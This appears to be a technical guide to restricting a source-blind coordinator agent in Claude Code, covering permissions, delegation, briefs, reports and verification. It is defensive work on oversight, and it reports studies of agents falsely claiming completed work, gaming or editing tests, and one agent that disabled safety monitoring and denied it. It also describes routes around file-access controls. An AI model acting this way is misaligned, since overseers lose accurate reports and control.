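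The coordinator's reading ban should not be a session-wide permission rule, because subagents inherit the main conversation's rules and the workers would be unable to read too. An allow rule can't exempt the workers, since Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require confirmation, then allow rules. Subagents also draw their tools from those of the main conversation, so the owner should check that workers can still open files after the coordinator loses its file-reading tool.

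Claude Code can match some tool-call arguments directly, for example to stop the coordinator from starting workers on an expensive model. For more complicated checks, the owner can add a *hook*, a small program that inspects each call before it runs and can block it. Restrictions at the data level are harder to enforce. Software can easily cap a report at 400 tokens, but it can't reliably distinguish a harmless phrase from a quoted line of code.

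### Why removing the file reader achieves little by itself

A coordinator without a file-reading tool can still read source code if it has a general shell. Anthropic gives the similar example of an agent that has no editing tools but can still change files through a shell.

Rules about particular commands only partly prevent the coordinator from reading source code. Claude Code applies a ban on reading a path to its own file tools and to shell commands that it recognises as reading files, but not to every program that a command may start. Rules for shell commands match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The web shop's coordinator doesn't need a shell for its work, so removing the shell is simpler and safer than listing forbidden commands.

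A search tool also returns source, since its results contain the matching lines. Claude Code accepts a rule banning its search tool from a directory but doesn't enforce it. The rule has to ban *reading* the directory, and Claude Code then makes a best effort to apply it to searches too. If a coordinator should see no code, it is easier to remove the search tool entirely.

Connectors, which link an agent to outside services, can give it access to another copy of the repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and all of them work in every repository the user can access. A coordinator with this connector could read the code there even if its local files were blocked. If it has to comment on issues,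 the owner should allow only the commenting tool and use a token without access to code.

Source code can also reach the coordinator without a tool call. In Claude Code, a user can attach a file by mentioning it in the request, and a connected editor can share the open file. The web shop's owner should start the coordinator outside the editor and describe the fault in words.

An operating-system *sandbox* limits a shell more firmly because it applies to every program that a command starts. But Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while file tools, hooks and connectors on the user's machine run outside it. The sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set Claude Code to exit instead. The University of Vermont gives its users a table showing which control covers which tools, and notes that users can widen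 the sandbox's file access but can't override denials that administrators set.

The most thorough solution is to run the coordinator in a container without the repository. Subagents in Claude Code start in the main session's working directory, so the shop would have to run its workers as separate sessions outside that container.

The configuration also needs protection. A project can keep its agent definitions in the repository, and Claude Code applies changes to them within a few seconds. A worker with broad write access might change the coordinator's permissions, even by accident during a cleanup. An administrator can prevent this by storing the coordinator's definition in managed settings that workers can't write to, since those settings take precedence over the project's version.

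### What the coordinator can do through its workers

In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues treat an agent's effective authority as a set of operations on resources, including those it can cause through credentials and tool servers. A coordinator's set also includes what its workers can do:

*E*(coordinator) = *D*(coordinator) ∪ *E*(worker 1) ∪ *E*(worker 2) ∪ …

*D* is what the coordinator can do with its own tools, and *E*(worker) is what each worker it may start can do. The formula gives an upper limit because a worker might misunderstand or refuse an order.

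The web shop's coordinator has no file reader in *D*, but removing that reader changes *E* very little if a repair worker can read and change all 400 files. The owner has to restrict the workers to limit the damage from a bad instruction by the coordinator.

A *task-scoped grant* gives a worker authority for one task and expires when the task ends. The worker that repairs the login cookie might be allowed to read everything in the repository except the payment key, change files in the login directory, and run the tests. The grant should also end if the coordinator stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that workers may otherwise keep running unnoticed after somebody shuts down the agent that started them.

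Security designs usually let a grant become only narrower as one agent passes it to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires this for the purpose of the work, the data, the operations and the permitted destinations. For operations, the rule is

operations(worker) ⊆ operations(coordinator)

*Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that may send contract summaries to the user and to internal systems, and that starts a second agent to format them. The first agent can limit the second to sending summaries to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address, the software rejects the grant before the second agent starts. The paper points out that only recording who passed authority to whom doesn't achieve this, because a record doesn't narrow the authority.

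This rule doesn't fit a coordinator without source access very well, because the coordinator can't pass on a read permission it doesn't have. The owner could give the coordinator a read permission that it can only delegate, or the workers could get their permissions from somebody else.

Quarry Systems' *The privilege boundary* describes the second approach in agora, a system for running agents. People define the types of worker, including their instructions and access, and the coordinator can only select from them. The coordinator has nine tools, which start and monitor work or list the available types. None of them can create a worker type or extend its access. If one could, an attacker who misled the coordinator could have it create a more powerful worker. Each time the developers build the software, an automated check compares the list of tools with the nine approved names and fails the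 build if any have been added. The web shop could easily copy this check.

A fixed worker type has broader permissions than a single task needs, though. A general repair worker, for example, must be able to change any directory that might need a repair. If the coordinator selects the directory for each task, it can still reach the whole repository over several tasks. The owner, or ordinary software following the owner's request, should therefore decide which directories the job may access.

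### Restrictions lost in delegation

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well a user's restrictions survive delegation when there is no attacker. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user asked for some preparation but forbade certain actions, such as issuing a payment, without the user's approval. In the centrally coordinated teams, supervisors divided up the work, and only the workers at the bottom used the tools.

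A single agent carried out a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The centrally coordinated teams did so in 11.7%, although their supervisors had no direct access to the tools. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Teams with more levels also had more agents, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The web shop has one level, so 2.7% is the better comparison.

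Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. The first checked every pending call against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in every model configuration but lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second passed a narrowing set of permissions from agent to agent. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points.

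*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends narrowing authority at each handoff and checking it again before each privileged action. The results suggest relying more on the check. Narrow grants that a person defines in advance may still work, but the results are a good reason to test them on ordinary work first. In the web shop, the software that publishes a release should compare it with what the owner approved, regardless of what the coordinator or the worker has written about it.

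### Orchestration is not authorization

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) makes the more general objection that orchestration determines which agent does what and in which order, but not whether an action may take place. The coordinator's brief for the first investigation of the web shop included the order "Change nothing", which is only an instructed restriction if the worker has an editor.

Fatmi proposes a separate check between the agents and their tools. It takes the proposed action *A*, the policy *P* and the current state *S*, and returns a decision:

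*d* = *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*)

A check on each call permits the action, denies it or defers it to somebody who can approve it. If the check fails or lacks information, the action doesn't run. In a test on one workstation, half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, so delay is a weak argument against checking every call.

The distinction is useful, but Fatmi, who works for the company behind Faramesh, exaggerates when he calls it structurally impossible for orchestration software to refuse an action. Claude Code starts subagents and also refuses calls that break its permission rules. One product can do both, as long as the permission check doesn't depend on the coordinator's judgment. The check also can't correct a bad policy. If the policy lets a repair worker edit every file, the check will allow an unnecessary edit to the pricing code.

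### An acceptance test with a marker

The owner can test the configuration by putting a harmless, meaningless string, such as "heron-lantern-5821", in a comment in one source file. It should appear nowhere else and look nothing like a real password. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start a new session and ask the coordinator to report the marker in that file without using a worker. Don't include the marker in the request.
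2. Search the log of everything the coordinator received for the marker. Its answer isn't enough, because a model may decline to open a file that it could have opened.
3. Repeat the request for each kind of tool the coordinator still has, including every connector.
4. Ask an investigating worker to find the marker. If it can't, the marker may be missing or the workers may have lost their access, and the coordinator's failure proves nothing.
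5. Have the coordinator ask an investigating worker to replace the marker. The software should refuse the edit, and the file should stay the same.
6. Have the coordinator ask a worker to quote the line with the marker.

The last request may well succeed, because a reports-only coordinator can receive whatever a worker writes. It should fail if the owner has banned code from reports. Either way, the result shows how much of the code the coordinator can get through its workers.

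The requests have to go through the agents. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox in a similar way, by having the agent try to create an empty file outside the permitted directories. It warns that a command the user types usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it.

If the software enforces the limit, one clean run per route is fairly convincing, because the same rule applies to the same call every time. A limit that is only an instruction to the coordinator would need far more runs. Even if the coordinator stays away from the file in all 30 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). The owner should repeat the test after every update to the software, the connectors or the worker types.

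### Limits that are too tight

A configuration can pass this test and still be bad, because a coordinator that can't do anything will never see the marker either. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a system prevents.

A stalled task can mean that the agent lacks a permission it needs, but there are other causes. In the study of privilege labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks when given no added instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got a temporary error each time, and stopped. The least-privilege instruction, which also advised retrying, raised completion to 32.0%. The web shop's owner should check the log for refused calls before broadening an agent's permissions.

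Another sign is a stream of permission requests. By default, Roo Code asked the user to approve the start and the completion of every subtask, so a job with twelve subtasks required 24 approvals. Users who get that many requests may stop reading them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if the shop's owner approves everything within a second or two, the approvals provide little protection.

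Tired users also tend to grant lasting permissions. In Claude Code, if a user approves a background worker's request for the rest of the session, the approval applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A permission the owner meant for the cookie repair may then cover every later worker with the same tool.

The remedy is to sort the requests by risk. If every repair worker asks to run the tests, the owner should add that permission to the worker type. Surapani and colleagues would require a person's approval only for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions, permission changes and deployments. In the web shop, the owner would then have perhaps one or two decisions to make per job.

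### Elastic least privilege

Temporary permissions could reduce the need to choose between granting an agent broad access and having it constantly ask for more. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. The owner sets the maximum it can borrow. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much of the budget it will use before it acts. When the time limit passes or the budget runs out, the software withdraws the extra access.

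The cost per minute depends on the power of the borrowed permissions and on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, it is

cost = (sum of the weights) / (1 − *φ*)

In the paper's example, reading has weight 1 and writing has weight 3. The forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. *φ* is the share of these parts already present. An agent that has seen public bug reports has one of them, so reading a public repository uses 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write there adds a second part, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) / (1 − 2/3) = 12 units per minute.

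An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The researchers chose these numbers as an illustration and haven't shown that agents would plan this economically. The October study of privilege labels tested only visible costs, without a budget, and found that labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools.

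The web shop's coordinator reads customer complaints, which are untrusted, and publishes releases. If a worker reads the private code, the session has all three parts of the forbidden combination, because workers share the session's history with the agent that started them. That history remains after the worker's access expires. The software would therefore block the coordinator from publishing a release unless the owner approved it as an exception, even though the coordinator has never opened a file.

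## Writing briefs and reports for a coordinator that cannot look

A reports-only coordinator knows the web shop's code only from its workers' reports, and the workers know the job only from the coordinator's briefs. A vague sentence in either does more harm than it would if the coordinator could open the file and check.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement on web search. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator without search tools had to delegate each item to a second copy of the same model and saw only the copy's final answer. For facts from before the models' training cutoff, both setups got 77% right on average. For newer facts, the single agent got 75% right and the delegating pair 66%.

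The shop's private code is more like the newer facts, because the coordinator can't have learned it in training. But the effect of forced delegation varied a lot between models. On recent economic growth figures, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 89% to 35% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 68% to 73%. Both models date from 2025.

### The parts of a brief

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommends giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first, the company let its lead agent write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

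Roo Code's delegation instructions covered similar points and added that the brief overrides the worker's general instructions where the two conflict. In slides from UT Austin that apply Anthropic's list to a bug, the worker stops after finding one falsifiable cause or after 12 minutes.

A bad brief for the web shop might read: "Look into the session problem. It's probably the Redis timeout. Fix whatever is wrong." The worker can't tell from this what the customers experience, which files it may change or when it has finished. The Redis timeout is also a guess. Many sites store sessions in Redis, a database, but nobody has told the coordinator that this shop does.

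Orchestrators in the web search experiment often invented details like this. GPT-5 turned a question about a 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, into one about a song with the same title, and the worker correctly returned the song's release year, 2015. When GPT-5 delegated questions about new books and specified what kind of work each title was, it was right at most 6% of the time. Banning guesses could also do harm. In another case, an author's name that the orchestrator added from memory helped the worker find the right book. A reasonable compromise is to label guesses as guesses, although Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this.

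A better brief would look like this:

| Part | Text for the worker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out why the shop logs customers out before their 24 hours are up. |
| Known facts | The owner has had complaints since the last release. Unconfirmed guess: the login cookie expires too early. |
| Scope | All code that creates, renews or deletes a session, and the settings it uses. |
| Limits | Change nothing. Do not open the payment key. |
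| Expected output | At most 400 tokens: the finding with file and line, the evidence, what you did not check, anything surprising, and where you saved the full record. |
| Stopping condition | Stop when you have one cause that a test could disprove, or after 40 tool calls. Report what is still open. |

The stopping condition has to fit the goal. Stopping at one cause makes sense for a first diagnosis, but a worker listing every place that sets a cookie should continue until it has examined every match. Anthropic put effort limits into its lead agent's instructions because agents are bad at judging how much work to put into a task. Anthropic suggests 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and 10 to 15 per worker for comparisons. Those numbers are for web research, and tracing a fault through forty files will usually take more.

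Workers may also lack standing instructions that the coordinator assumes they have. Garg assumed that subagents would follow the coding guidance active in the main session, but found that they don't inherit it. He now has the orchestrator name the relevant guidance in each brief and point to its file instead of pasting in the text.

A brief can also be too long. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude Code run that put up to 60 findings from each of several investigations into an 80,000-character brief. The worker investigated everything again and ran out of time before it wrote the required file.

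Li and colleagues reviewed 1,062 runs of three coding agents and recorded 804 coordination failures. Only 23 were incomplete briefs, compared with 213 conflicts between agents writing at the same time. But the main agents in these runs could read the code and fill in some gaps themselves, so incomplete briefs probably cause a larger share of failures when the coordinator can't read the code.

### A report that keeps the important detail

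Suppose the worker finds that the login cookie lasts 15 minutes because the login code takes the cookie's lifetime from a setting named `SESSION_MINUTES`. While searching for that name, it finds that the payment page uses the same setting to close unattended pages. A bad report would be: "Found it. The login cookie's lifetime is too short. It's a simple change in the settings file."

The coordinator then orders a worker to raise `SESSION_MINUTES` to 1,440 (24 hours). The logouts stop, but an unattended payment page now stays open for a day. This worker found the missing fact but left it out of its report, which differs from a planning gap in which no worker ever found it.

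A good report needs only a few more lines:

- Finding: the login cookie expires after 15 minutes. `login/cookie.py`, line 42, takes the lifetime from `SESSION_MINUTES` in `settings.py`, line 18.
- Evidence: I logged in on a test copy and moved the clock forward 16 minutes. The shop logged me out.
- Not checked: the settings on the live server, which are not in the repository.
- Surprise: `payment/timeout.py`, line 9, uses the same setting to close unattended payment pages.
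- Full record: `reports/session-01.md`, written for code version 4f2a.

With this report, the coordinator can request a separate setting for the login cookie and leave the payment page unchanged. If it has only the bad report, it can recover the detail by asking, "Which other files use the setting you want to change, and what for?" It can ask this without suspecting that the payment page is involved, so it could ask before every change to something that several parts of the program might share. Asking takes only one more brief and report.

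There is some evidence that good notes save work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 repair tasks and had another agent take over. Every successor got the same half-finished repository, and some also got notes on the work so far. Compared with the repository alone, notes lowered the median number of steps by 20% to 46%, depending on the successor model and the type of notes. The share of solved tasks rose by 1 to 11 percentage points, but the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three successor models.

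Notes with fixed fields, including changed files, test evidence and uncertainty, did no better overall than free summaries, so the fields are useful mainly as a checklist. The agents that took over the work could open the repository to fill gaps in the notes, so the experiment may understate how much a coordinator without that access depends on the notes.

The "not checked" line is there because a coordinator doesn't see the errors its workers run into. In the web search experiment, when a website refused access to a page, the single agent still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for the delegating pair. Asking workers to report failures is sensible and takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably make up for the coordinator not seeing them. When Stojanovska and colleagues instructed workers to report inaccessible pages, accuracy on the growth figures under forced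 delegation rose from 35% to 44% for GPT-5 but fell from 73% to 64% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

### From a requirement to a remark

A summary can also include a detail but understate its importance. If the worker writes that the payment page "also uses this setting, which may be worth a look at some point", the coordinator learns about the connection but has no reason to wait.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how a requirement can weaken when a review is rewritten as a handoff, using simulated office tasks. A reviewer first correctly identified a requirement that had to be met before an action, such as security approval before sending a document. A second step turned the review into a handoff, and an executor that saw the handoff but not the original policy chose what to do. In one comparison, light summaries weakened the requirement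 in 25% of cases, but the executor never took a forbidden action. Ordinary handoffs weakened it in every case, and the executor took a forbidden action in 54% of cases.

The rates probably overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose handoff styles that they expected to weaken requirements and set up the executor to proceed when a handoff contained only caveats. The repair they tested is still useful. They took handoffs that led to forbidden actions 85% of the time and added an explicit stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. These additions reduced the rate to zero. Without the explicit stop, the rate was 7%, while leaving out any one of the other three additions left it at zero.

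The web shop's worker could write: "Stop: do not raise `SESSION_MINUTES` until the payment page has its own timeout. The owner decides how long that should be. Meanwhile, the login cookie can get a separate setting." This takes about 40 tokens.

Measuring what a summary has lost is difficult, because a shorter text also makes the reader's work easier. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects. Let *G*(summary) be the negative logarithm of the chance that an agent succeeds when it starts from a summary, and *G*(full) the same for an agent that starts from the full record. If *A* is the extra loss that the longer context alone would cause, the *handoff tax* is

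*h* = *G*(summary) − *G*(full) + *A*

Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time either way, and *A* is 0.1. Then *h* is also 0.1, so the missing information hurt about as much as the shorter context helped. A better summary could therefore still improve the results, even though this one looks harmless.

### What the coordinator can safely leave unread

Programmers have long worked with code they haven't read. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave the classic argument for this, now known as *information hiding*. He compared two ways to divide a small indexing program into modules, meaning separate work assignments. The usual way makes each processing step a module, and all of them use the same format for storing text. A programmer who changes how the program packs characters into memory must therefore change every module.

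In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the storage module depends on the storage format, so changing the format affects only that module. The others call its functions, for example to get the third character of a given word. The functions and the rules for using them form the module's *interface*, which should reveal as little as possible about how the module works.

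A coordinator can plan from interfaces in the same way. To plan a "keep me logged in" box for the web shop, it needs to know that the session code has a function for extending a session, what information that function requires and what happens if the session has already expired. It doesn't need to know how the servers store sessions.

The coordinator can plan from interfaces alone only if they are complete. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes an interface as the set of assumptions a user may make about a module. The login code and the payment page both depend on `SESSION_MINUTES`, so whoever changes the setting for one needs to know about the other. If neither interface mentions the setting, a plan based on them will miss the connection.

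Parnas recalls that at Philips around 1970, a database developer drew the layout of a data structure on a napkin for a colleague writing a compiler, and the compiler team copied the napkin into their files. Months later the layout changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the two products failed when the teams combined them. Code that a worker quotes in a report can go out of date in the same way.

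Agents make similar mistakes when nobody defines the interface. In one run that Li and colleagues reviewed, a worker wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". This and other mismatches caused nine failures in the first combined test run.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, initially rejected Parnas's idea. His project gave every programmer a workbook with all the documentation, and within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. In *Why Did The Tower of Babel Fail?*, Brooks (1975) objected that hiding the details requires interfaces to be defined completely and precisely. He agreed that such interfaces were good design, but called relying on them to be perfect "a recipe for disaster".

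Brooks (1995) wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong" about information hiding, which he had come to see as the only way to raise the level of software design. But he still warned that programmers who can't see behind an interface may misunderstand exactly what it does, which leads to bugs.

Parnas's argument supports the coordinator's restriction only in part. It justifies shielding the programmer of one module from the details of the others, but somebody still has to choose the modules and define their interfaces. Brooks's 1975 chapter distinguishes two roles. A *producer* assembles the team, divides the work and sets the schedule, while a *technical director* designs the system and sketches its internal structure. A coordinator without source access is suited to the producer role, but it needs a worker to act as technical director by reading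 the code and keeping a description of the interfaces up to date. Brooks thought a producer could be in charge of a large project, but only if he backed the director's technical decisions nearly every time.

Interfaces are also less helpful for finding faults than for adding features. For example, sessions may expire after 15 minutes even though the interface description lists their length as 24 hours. The coordinator can use the description to decide where a worker should look, but finding the mismatch requires reading the code or running a test.

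### Garg's status check

Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes in his July 2026 article how a status check can undo efforts to keep reports short. He had four subagents working on one code base when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. He agreed, expecting a brief update, but the tool returned a background agent's entire transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. A second check did the same.

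If each transcript had 30,000 tokens, the two checks would add 60,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context, about seven times as many as the web shop's twelve briefs and reports combined. A worker's transcript usually includes the files it has opened, so checking status this way would also show source code to a coordinator without source access.

Garg asked the orchestrator to review its own delegation, and it ranked the status checks as more expensive than all the work the four agents had duplicated. He warns that this ranking is only the orchestrator's account, because he had no token counts for individual calls. The transcripts themselves were real. He then added four rules to the instructions that every session loads:

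1. Run two to four agents at a time. Before starting five or more, consider merging tasks that share files or conventions.
2. Don't ask background agents for their status if the answer is already known, and don't fetch a full transcript to answer a small question.
3. Don't let agents that run at the same time use git commands that affect the whole repository.
4. If tasks need the same files, merge them instead of starting more agents.

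The third rule came from an incident in which an agent temporarily set aside uncommitted changes across the whole project while others were writing files, though nothing broke. Garg chose the numbers for his own work with Claude Sonnet 5 and doesn't present them as general limits.

The rule about transcripts is only an instruction to the coordinator. The web shop could enforce it by giving the coordinator a status tool that returns only the task's state (waiting, running, finished or stuck) and the time of the worker's last action. People debugging the system would still need the full transcripts, but they can open them outside the coordinator's session.

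### Passing results by reference

When a useful result is too long for a report, Anthropic suggests that the worker save it in a file and send the coordinator only a reference. This uses fewer tokens and avoids the errors that arise when one agent retells another's work.

Suppose a worker writes a 6,000-token map of the web shop's session code, and three repair workers need it. If the map passes through the coordinator, it takes up 6,000 tokens when it arrives and another 18,000 when the coordinator copies it into three briefs. If the worker saves it as a file, the coordinator needs perhaps 400 tokens for the report and 60 to give the file's location in all three briefs.

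References work best for material that another worker needs word for word, such as test logs, lists of files or a patch. The report should include the shared payment setting even if the map also contains it, because the coordinator needs it for its next decision and may not be able to open the map.

The next worker may benefit from a much fuller record than the coordinator should receive. When KC and Budathoki gave successors the interrupted agent's complete log, the successors needed 57% to 59% fewer steps than with the repository alone and solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks. The first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the log, compared with about 10,000 when successors received notes instead. A worker taking over a half-finished repair could therefore open the full log, while the coordinator reads only the summary.

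*MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, passes work between agents only through files with a fixed structure. Its planning agent writes a folder for each step, containing instructions that point to the data files needed. The agent that carries out the plan doesn't receive the original problem description, so it can't recover anything the plan left out. The web shop could reduce this risk by letting repair workers open the original investigation as well as the coordinator's brief. Each saved file should also identify the version of the code it describes, because the next repair may change the line numbers.

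### Workers that learn the same code

Two of Garg's four subagents were changing different files in the same part of the program. Both had to learn the same architecture, testing conventions and surrounding code before starting. Garg concluded that he should divide work by the knowledge it requires, a principle he calls *cognitive locality*.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* similarly advises that an agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, because it already knows the code. Anthropic mentions an experiment in which separate agents for planning, implementation, testing and review used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work. It gives no figures for that experiment, but reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Work is easier to divide when components have clear interfaces, which is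 another reason to describe the interfaces first.

If three workers each read the same 15 files from the web shop before starting their repairs, they read 112,500 tokens of source in total. One worker doing all three repairs would read the files once, or 37,500 tokens, but the repairs would take longer and its context would fill up.

A coordinator that can't see the code has trouble predicting such overlaps. It could ask the first investigating worker to list the files each proposed repair would need, then merge the repairs whose lists are nearly the same.

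The coordinator can also have one worker explore and pass on what it learned. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematics into computer-checked proofs, the orchestrator can attach a scouting agent's memo to later briefs. The agent writing a proof can then use the results the scout found without repeating the search.

The same applies when a worker fails and the coordinator tries again. Li and colleagues counted 25 cases in which a replacement worker started over without its predecessor's findings. In one, Claude Code kept restarting stalled design tasks with the same brief, and each replacement reread the source. Time ran out after four attempts, and the main code file still didn't exist. A second brief should include what the first worker learned and set a narrower next step.

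The repetition is sometimes worthwhile. If three workers investigate rival explanations for the logouts, they should probably read the code independently. A shared memo identifying the login cookie as the cause would save tokens, but it could lead all three to overlook a fault in the session store.

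## Checking code the coordinator has not read

When a worker reports that it has repaired the web shop's login cookie, a coordinator without source access can't open the file to check whether the report is true, mistaken or made up. This is the restriction's main safety drawback, because the coordinator may then publish a release based on the report of the agent that did the work.

Coordinators that can read code don't always check it either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another Claude model, which cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The restriction therefore removes a check that some coordinators skip anyway, and the checks in this section are worth having whether or not the coordinator can read code.

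### False and mistaken completion reports

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for teams of agents on over 200 tasks and sorted the failures by type. Nearly a quarter of the failures were stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) or incorrect verification (9.1%). One team's verifier checked that its chess program compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's actual objective raised success by 15.6%. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the shares are probably different now.

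Newer agents still report results they haven't achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported.

They also classified 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

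The 37% includes small errors such as a wrong count, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the work failed. The sessions came from early adopters who publish their logs, so other developers' agents may do better or worse.

In a controlled test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit, in which all the files fit into the model's context window. A file counted as touched if the agent received even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

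Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file. But when they missed files, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, this share was higher with delegation than without.

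These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, since Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Models may also be improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. But OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened internal safety monitoring and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

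### Judging a report by its text

A coordinator that can't see the code may not be able to recognise a suspicious report either. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification.

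Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe that an agent had finished, whether or not it had. Removing the closing message didn't solve the problem. These judges read the whole conversation, which is more than a coordinator sees if it reads only reports, but they were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A current model does better if it can compare the report with the worker's record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the preceding transcript and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Their FaithDetector, which uses the same model to check each claim against the transcript, caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

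The web shop could run such a checker outside the coordinator's session and return only the numbers of the unsupported claims. The coordinator would then learn which parts of a report to doubt without seeing any code. But the checker can only establish that the report matches the transcript. If the worker ran a poor test and described it accurately, the report can pass the check even if the repair is wrong.

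An independent check may work better. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Advani acknowledges that one such setting isn't enough to show that the check made the difference.

### Tests run by the surrounding software

The first check should be a set of tests that ordinary software runs after the worker has finished. The software takes the exact version of the code that the worker wants to deliver, copies it to a clean directory, and runs the tests there. It records the result where no worker can change it. The coordinator receives "passed" or "failed" from the software, so it doesn't have to rely on the worker's account.

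According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs a hook called `TaskCompleted` when an agent marks a task as complete. If the hook returns a particular error code, the task stays open and the agent receives feedback. The shop could therefore use the hook to keep every repair task open until the tests pass.

This catches code that doesn't run, changes that break tested features, and claims about tests that the worker never ran. It also prevents version mix-ups, like the one behind the "deployed and healthy" report, as long as the software publishes only the version it tested.

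Code can pass its tests and still fail in cases they don't cover. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add the same indexes to every version of a database table. Its two tests passed and it reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped tables that already had a certain kind of key. In another of their cases, a plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, using a stand-in for the real program. The agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

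A worker may also change the tests. If a test expects the shop's customers to stay logged in for 24 hours, a worker could change the expected time to 15 minutes or delete the test. The software can undo such changes by restoring the original test files before it runs them. Some repairs require new tests, so the shop needs a separate way to approve test changes.

Protecting the test files doesn't stop a worker from writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. If the test always logs in as the same customer, the worker could exempt that customer from being logged out. Hiding some tests from the worker makes this harder. A worker that is trying to solve the problem can also write a wrong patch that passes inadequate tests. Yang and colleagues cite research into wrong patches that were counted as solutions, so success rates based on a project's tests, including the rates for ManagerWorker,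 may be somewhat too high.

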